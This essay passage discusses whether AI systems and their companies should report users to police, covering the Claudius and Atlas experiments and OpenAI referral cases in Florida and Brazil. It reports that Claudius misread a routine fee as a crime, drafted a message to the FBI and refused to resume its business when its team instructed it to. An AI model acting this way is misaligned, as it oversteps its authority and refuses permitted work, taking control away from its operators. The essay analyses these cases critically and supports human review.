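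After ten days without a sale, Claudius closed the business, then noticed that its account was still being charged a $2 fee. It wrote a message to the FBI's cybercrime division reporting an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime", according to BGR's *An AI Chatbot Tried To Contact The FBI*. The message never left the company, because the team checks everything Claudius sends. When the team told it to continue the business, Claudius refused and wrote that the matter now belonged to law enforcement.

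Claudius correctly detected the fee, but it misclassified a routine billing matter as a crime and immediately chose the most drastic response. A person would probably have asked somebody about the fee. A guardrail on outgoing messages prevented any harm.

A second test produced a more measured response. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.5, under the name Atlas, assisted a fictional AI safety team at Anthropic. It could read staff messages, calendars and research files, and its instructions told it to be helpful and honest and to "do the right thing, even when it's hard". The researchers then led it to conflicting results in a safety evaluation of a forthcoming model, which made it look as if the company was hiding a serious risk.

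Atlas first raised the problem with members of the team, then emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to make sure he had seen the results. This resembles a care robot that speaks through the door before going in, since Atlas tried the people closest to the problem first and kept the information inside the company.

The instruction to do the right thing may well have encouraged Atlas to act, so the test does not show what the model would do with neutral instructions. Each account also describes a single episode, which can show that a model is capable of reporting someone but not how often it would. To measure that, researchers would need to run the same scenario many times with different instructions. They would also need to include innocent situations that look suspicious, such as an odd fee, because a model that reports all of these is of little use even if it also reports every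 fraud.

O'Reilly's article argues against letting models report their users at all, because models cannot easily judge a person's intentions and would make false accusations. The article also warns that police and legislators might press companies to keep the behaviour once they know it is possible. Under OpenAI's procedure, by contrast, people review a case before anyone contacts the police, and the company can be held accountable for their decision. A model with an email account could skip that review, so its developer should make it report to a person inside the organisation and should block its messages to outside authorities by default.

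### Should companies have a duty to report?

The main argument for a duty to alert others is that a company may be the only one to see a warning. In one Florida case, a 25-year-old man began by writing to ChatGPT about his breakup and went on to make detailed threats to rape and kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. Telegrafi's *Shkroi në ChatGPT planet për përdhunimin dhe vrasjen e ish-të dashurës* reports that OpenAI told the FBI. In May the FBI gave two months of chats to the local sheriff's office, where an officer concluded that they showed planning and were more than emotional outbursts. The police arrested the man that month, and in August he pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking and two other charges. The court sentenced him to eight years' probation.

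This is good evidence that a referral can help, although nobody can know whether he would have carried out the threats. The woman had also received threatening calls and messages from him, so the police could compare what he told ChatGPT with what he had done, while OpenAI could see only the chats. A referral is most useful when it lets someone combine the chats with other evidence.

A Brazilian case is harder to assess. Rijo describes a 36-year-old farmer whom the authorities accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which sent it on to Brazil. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released in August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says that he is not guilty and that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators lacked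 replies that might have shown whether he was writing fiction or whether ChatGPT had encouraged him. A company that reports a user should keep the whole exchange and make the relevant parts available to both sides.

Reporting may also discourage people from seeking help. Someone with frightening thoughts about hurting a relative might discuss them with an assistant because the conversation seems private. If that person expects a visit from the police, they may say nothing, and the assistant cannot calm them or suggest a doctor. Al-Sibai, writing for the news site Futurism, described an angry public reaction when OpenAI disclosed that it might call the police. That reaction makes the concern plausible, though it does not show that people have stopped confiding in ChatGPT.

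A police visit can itself be dangerous. Officers who expect a violent person may injure someone who is only confused or distressed, and a suicidal person may panic. In the threshold formula for the bathroom, V, the harm of a needless intrusion, is therefore much larger for a police visit than for a message to a friend. This gives OpenAI a good reason to treat self-harm differently from threats to others. Its policy is weakest when an adult without a trusted contact has already taken an overdose and cannot or will not call for help. In that case, an ambulance would be easier to justify than the police, if OpenAI knew where to send it.

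A legal duty to report could make these problems worse. If a company risks a lawsuit whenever it fails to report a user who later kills someone, but loses little when it reports a harmless user, it will report too many people and scan conversations more closely.

A narrower duty, like the one California kept for therapists after *Tarasoff*, would cover the Florida threats because the man had made clear whom he wanted to kill. It might not have covered the Tumbler Ridge account, in which OpenAI's reviewers found no imminent plan. Legislators could extend the duty to worrying patterns without a clear target, but many harmless people write about violence, and companies would have to report far more of them to find the next attacker.
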